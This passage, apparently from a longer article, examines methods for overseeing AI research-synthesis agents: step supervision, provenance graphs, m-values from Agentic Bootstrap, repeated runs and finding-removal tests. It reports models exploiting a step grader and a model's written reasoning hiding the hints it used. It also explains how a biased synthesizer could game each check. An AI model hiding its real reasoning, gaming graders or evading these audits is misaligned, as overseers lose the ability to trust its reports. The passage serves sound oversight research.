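More worryingly, ACH users in an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and a third researcher tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. ACH doesn't specify how to divide evidence into rows, so an analyst could give Curveball one row or almost 100, one for each of his reports.

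Language models might follow the steps more faithfully than people do. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang et al., 2026) gave models structured techniques, including ACH, and asked them to propose explanations for incomplete evidence. The effects varied by model. The benchmark scores the hypotheses a model proposes, but not how well it chooses among them, so it remains unclear whether ACH improves a model's conclusions.

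### Supervising the synthesis in small steps

Ought, the lab that had argued for supervising how AI systems reason, tested this approach in 2023. Justin Reppert and colleagues there wrote programs in which a language model answered questions about scientific papers by completing a series of smaller tasks. A tool displayed what the model did at each step. When an answer was wrong, the developers looked for the failed step, then rewrote it or split it into smaller steps.

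| Task | Accuracy of a less decomposed program | Accuracy after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo used in a trial | 25% | 65% |
| Assess whether participants kept to their treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

These gains are large, but they come from both splitting up the task and repeatedly fixing the failures. Current models might do well on such questions without splitting up the task. Each question also had a known answer. The second program might have found that a fifth of the patients in trial C stopped taking drug X, but none of the tasks involved judging how much this should reduce the trial's weight in a conclusion drawn from several studies.

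Later that year, OpenAI researchers applied step-by-step supervision to mathematics. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a model. A grader trained on these labels picked a correct solution to 78% of test problems, compared with 72% for a grader trained only on whether final answers were right. However, people can usually agree on whether a step in mathematics is valid. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had tried similar graders for its R1 model without success. It found that steps in general reasoning were hard to define and judge, and that models learned to exploit the grader.

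A synthesizer can also write down reasonable steps that are not its real reasons. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

An overseer can make this harder by giving the steps to separate agents. An agent that decides how much weight to give trial C doesn't need to see the other results or know which answer the user wants. But whoever divides the question can still leave out a step, such as looking for harms. In theory, the main danger is that small biases that each look acceptable add up to a wrong conclusion, but none of these experiments measured how often that happens.

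### Records that link claims to evidence

In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed that research agents record how each claim in a report follows from its sources. The record is a graph whose nodes are source passages, reasoning steps, and claims, and each link has a label such as "supports" or "contradicts". An auditor could start from the claim "drug X reduces strokes" and follow the links back to the passages about trials A and B.

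They propose four measures of how easy a report is to audit:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to sources |
| Provenance soundness | Share of citations in which the source supports the claim |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between retrieved sources that the report discloses |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

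Rasheed and colleagues give a worked example about whether AI systems answer more accurately when they can search for documents, in which four sources lead to three claims. Without the record, coverage is 0.33, soundness is 0.25 and contradiction transparency is 0. With it, all three scores are 1. These figures aren't experimental results. Rasheed and colleagues didn't build versions of a system with and without the record and time people checking the reports, so their central claim, that the record would make checking a report take much less work than generating one, remains untested. The closest evidence is the AI-Q experiment, in which giving the orchestrator source snippets seemed to improve its citations slightly but not the overall quality of its reports.

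The record shows what supports each claim, but a synthesizer can still ignore evidence without lowering its scores. Suppose a report says that drug X roughly halved strokes in trials A and B. Every claim traces to a source and every citation is sound, so the report scores perfectly on coverage and soundness. If the agent never found trial C, the contradiction transparency score won't reveal the gap, because it counts only conflicts between sources the agent retrieved.

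Even if the agent retrieved trial C and left it out, the measure might miss the problem. Trial A found 60% fewer strokes and trial C found 2% fewer, but trial A was so small that its confidence interval runs from 87% fewer to 25% more. A careful checker would correctly say that the two results don't contradict each other. Trial C matters because it is much more informative, and none of the four measures takes that into account.

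An overseer could query the graph for every retrieved source that has no path to a claim. This would find trial C, provided the agent logged everything it retrieved. It would work well for 15 sources, but Kosmos reads 1,500 papers in an average run and can justifiably ignore many of them. The record also stores only an excerpt of each source. If the excerpt from trial C gives the stroke counts, the graph might not show that a fifth of the patients stopped treatment.

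Auditing could also create a bad incentive, because a claim that rests on one paper takes less time to verify than a judgment that weighs forty. A developer who rewards reports for being quick to verify may get reports that leave out such judgments.

### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

If an overseer can't tell whether a synthesis is sound, repeating it shows whether other analysts would have reached a similar result. Miao and colleagues quantify this with the m-value, the probability that an acceptable analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. The more familiar p-value is the probability that chance in the data would produce such an extreme result under one fixed analysis if there were no real effect.

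For a reported result t,

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result of t or less) and (share with a result of t or more)

The factor of two allows for extreme results in either direction. One human team studying immigration and support for welfare reported a strongly negative effect, with a z-statistic of −12.2. About 1.5% of the alternative analyses had results that low or lower, and doubling that share gives an m-value of 0.03.

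Before AI agents, few researchers could collect enough alternative analyses to calculate this. The procedure that Miao and colleagues call Agentic Bootstrap collects them in four steps:

1. A language model writes descriptions of analysts with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents per description analyse the data, logging every model they fit as well as the one they would report.
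3. An AI reviewer removes analyses with serious errors.
4. The m-value shows how far out the reported result lies among those that remain.

For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 analyses, most of which passed review. The whole set cost about $100, and an overseer can use it to assess any number of reports on the same question.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If these had been typical of the agents' analyses, 5% (about 45) would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% (about 121) did. The share below 0.01 was 1.8%, compared with an expected 1%. Among the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results.

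They read this as a sign of substantial selective reporting by the human teams. It may be, but the teams might also have worked differently from the agents. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried. If people make more varied choices than agents do, more of their results will be extreme even if they report everything. The teams also had little reason to search for a striking result, since their co-authorship didn't depend on it. And because the 897 analyses came from 42 teams, they aren't all independent evidence.

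A low m-value therefore means a result is unusual, not that it is wrong. An analyst who spots a flaw everyone else missed will get a low m-value despite having the best answer. A biased synthesizer who knows how the test works can aim for the middle of the distribution, or choose analyst descriptions that shift the middle. Miao and colleagues say an m-value has meaning only relative to a declared set of analyses, so the overseer should choose that set and run the agents.

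The method also works only if the conclusion fits on a scale, as an estimated effect does but a statement like "the evidence for drug X is promising but incomplete" does not. An overseer could have agents repeat the synthesis and sort their conclusions into "benefit", "no clear benefit" and "harm", but this would lose much of the detail readers care about.

### Errors that every run shares

Repeating the synthesis removes an error only if other runs don't make it too. Suppose each run of a synthesizer reaches the wrong conclusion on 20% of questions, and the overseer accepts the majority verdict. In the last column, half of those errors come from questions that every run gets wrong.

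| Runs | Majority wrong, if errors are independent | Majority wrong, if half the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 6% | 11% |
| 25 | less than 0.1% | 10% |

After the first few runs, repeating the synthesis makes the overseer more confident but doesn't make shared errors any rarer. The runs may rely on the same false source, as 25 syntheses of Curveball's reports would all repeat his lies. They may also tend toward the same method, like the 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's study that all chose the same type of trend regression.

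Using a different model helps to some extent. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their analyses with OpenAI's Codex instead of Claude Code, the two versions agreed 93% of the time on whether a human result's m-value fell below 0.05. Two unrelated tests that each flagged 13.5% of results would agree about 77% of the time. The m-values therefore don't depend heavily on one company's model, although both models could share blind spots.

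Averaging has worked well with people. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) used the same 50 analysts who judged the captured man's tribe. ACH didn't improve their accuracy, but recalibrating their probabilities and averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61%. This required no new evidence or training, so many of the analysts' errors must have been in different directions.

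A shared procedure might make such errors more alike. Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment in which people gave probabilities before and after using ACH. The averages of the earlier judgments were more accurate, and their advantage grew with the size of the group, as one would expect if ACH led people to make the same mistakes. An overseer who wants independent syntheses should therefore vary the instructions and the models, and keep the analysts from reading one another's work.

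### Removing findings one at a time

In Heuer's sixth step, the analyst asks how the conclusion would change if a few critical items of evidence were wrong. An overseer can test this by removing each finding in turn and having the synthesizer draw the conclusion again.

In an invented example, a report uses twelve findings to conclude that a chemical plant is probably making a nerve agent. The synthesizer starts at even odds. Findings 1 and 2 each triple the odds that the plant is making it, and findings 3 and 4 each double them. Finding 5 halves the odds, and finding 6 cuts them to a third. The other six, such as a high fence and trucks arriving at night, fit an ordinary pesticide plant equally well, so they don't change the odds. The final odds are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 ÷ 2 ÷ 3, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%.

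| Finding removed | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 1. An engineer says the plant makes a nerve agent | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2. A foreign intelligence service says so too | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 3. The plant bought a chemical used in nerve agents | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 4. Two former weapons chemists work there | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 5. Pesticide sales match the plant's capacity | 12 to 1 | 92% |
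| 6. Air samples show no trace of a nerve agent | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| Any one of 7 to 12 | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 1 and 2 together | 2 to 3 | 40% |

No single removal overturns the conclusion, but removing findings one at a time can miss a shared source. Suppose the foreign service got its information from the same engineer. If he is lying, both findings lose their support and the probability falls to 40%. Even if he is honest, the synthesizer should have counted his account only once, which gives 67%. Testing every combination of findings soon becomes impractical, so overseers should remove all findings from the same source together, which requires records of where each finding came from.

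The test shows which findings to vet most carefully. An overseer with time to investigate only two of the twelve should choose the engineer and the foreign service, not the fence. The tribe experiment suggests that people can learn to ask what their conclusions depend on, though the training didn't make their answers more accurate.

Removal can also reveal wrong weighting, which a citation check can't. The report that found a third fewer strokes on drug X had averaged the percentages from trials A, B and C. Here is how that average responds to each removal, compared with a result that pools all the patients:

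| Trial removed | Report's average | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% fewer strokes | 7% fewer |
| A (400 patients) | 21% fewer | 5% fewer |
| B (600 patients) | 31% fewer | 5% fewer |
| C (12,000 patients) | 50% fewer | 48% fewer |

Trial A has only 3% of the patients, but removing it lowers the report's estimate by 13 percentage points. An overseer could see from this that the smallest trial had far too much influence, even without knowing how the synthesizer had combined the trials.

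An AI synthesizer may give different answers to the same evidence, so each version needs several runs. Ten runs on the full set and ten on each of the twelve reduced sets would make 130 runs. If nine of the ten full runs reach the conclusion and eight of ten reach it without finding 3, the difference could easily be chance. If only two of ten reach it without finding 1, the conclusion clearly depends on that finding.

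A conclusion that stays the same after every removal may have broad support, or the synthesizer may have reached it without using the evidence. Removing all the findings at once can help distinguish these cases. The models tested in *MedMeta* reversed their conclusions when the evidence was negated, so models do respond to large changes. However, a model may still remember a removed trial from its training.

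A biased synthesizer can pass the test by collecting several weak findings that all support the same conclusion, so that removing any one of them doesn't change the result. The overseer also can remove only what the gatherers found. For drug X, the important test might be to add trial D, which nobody fetched.
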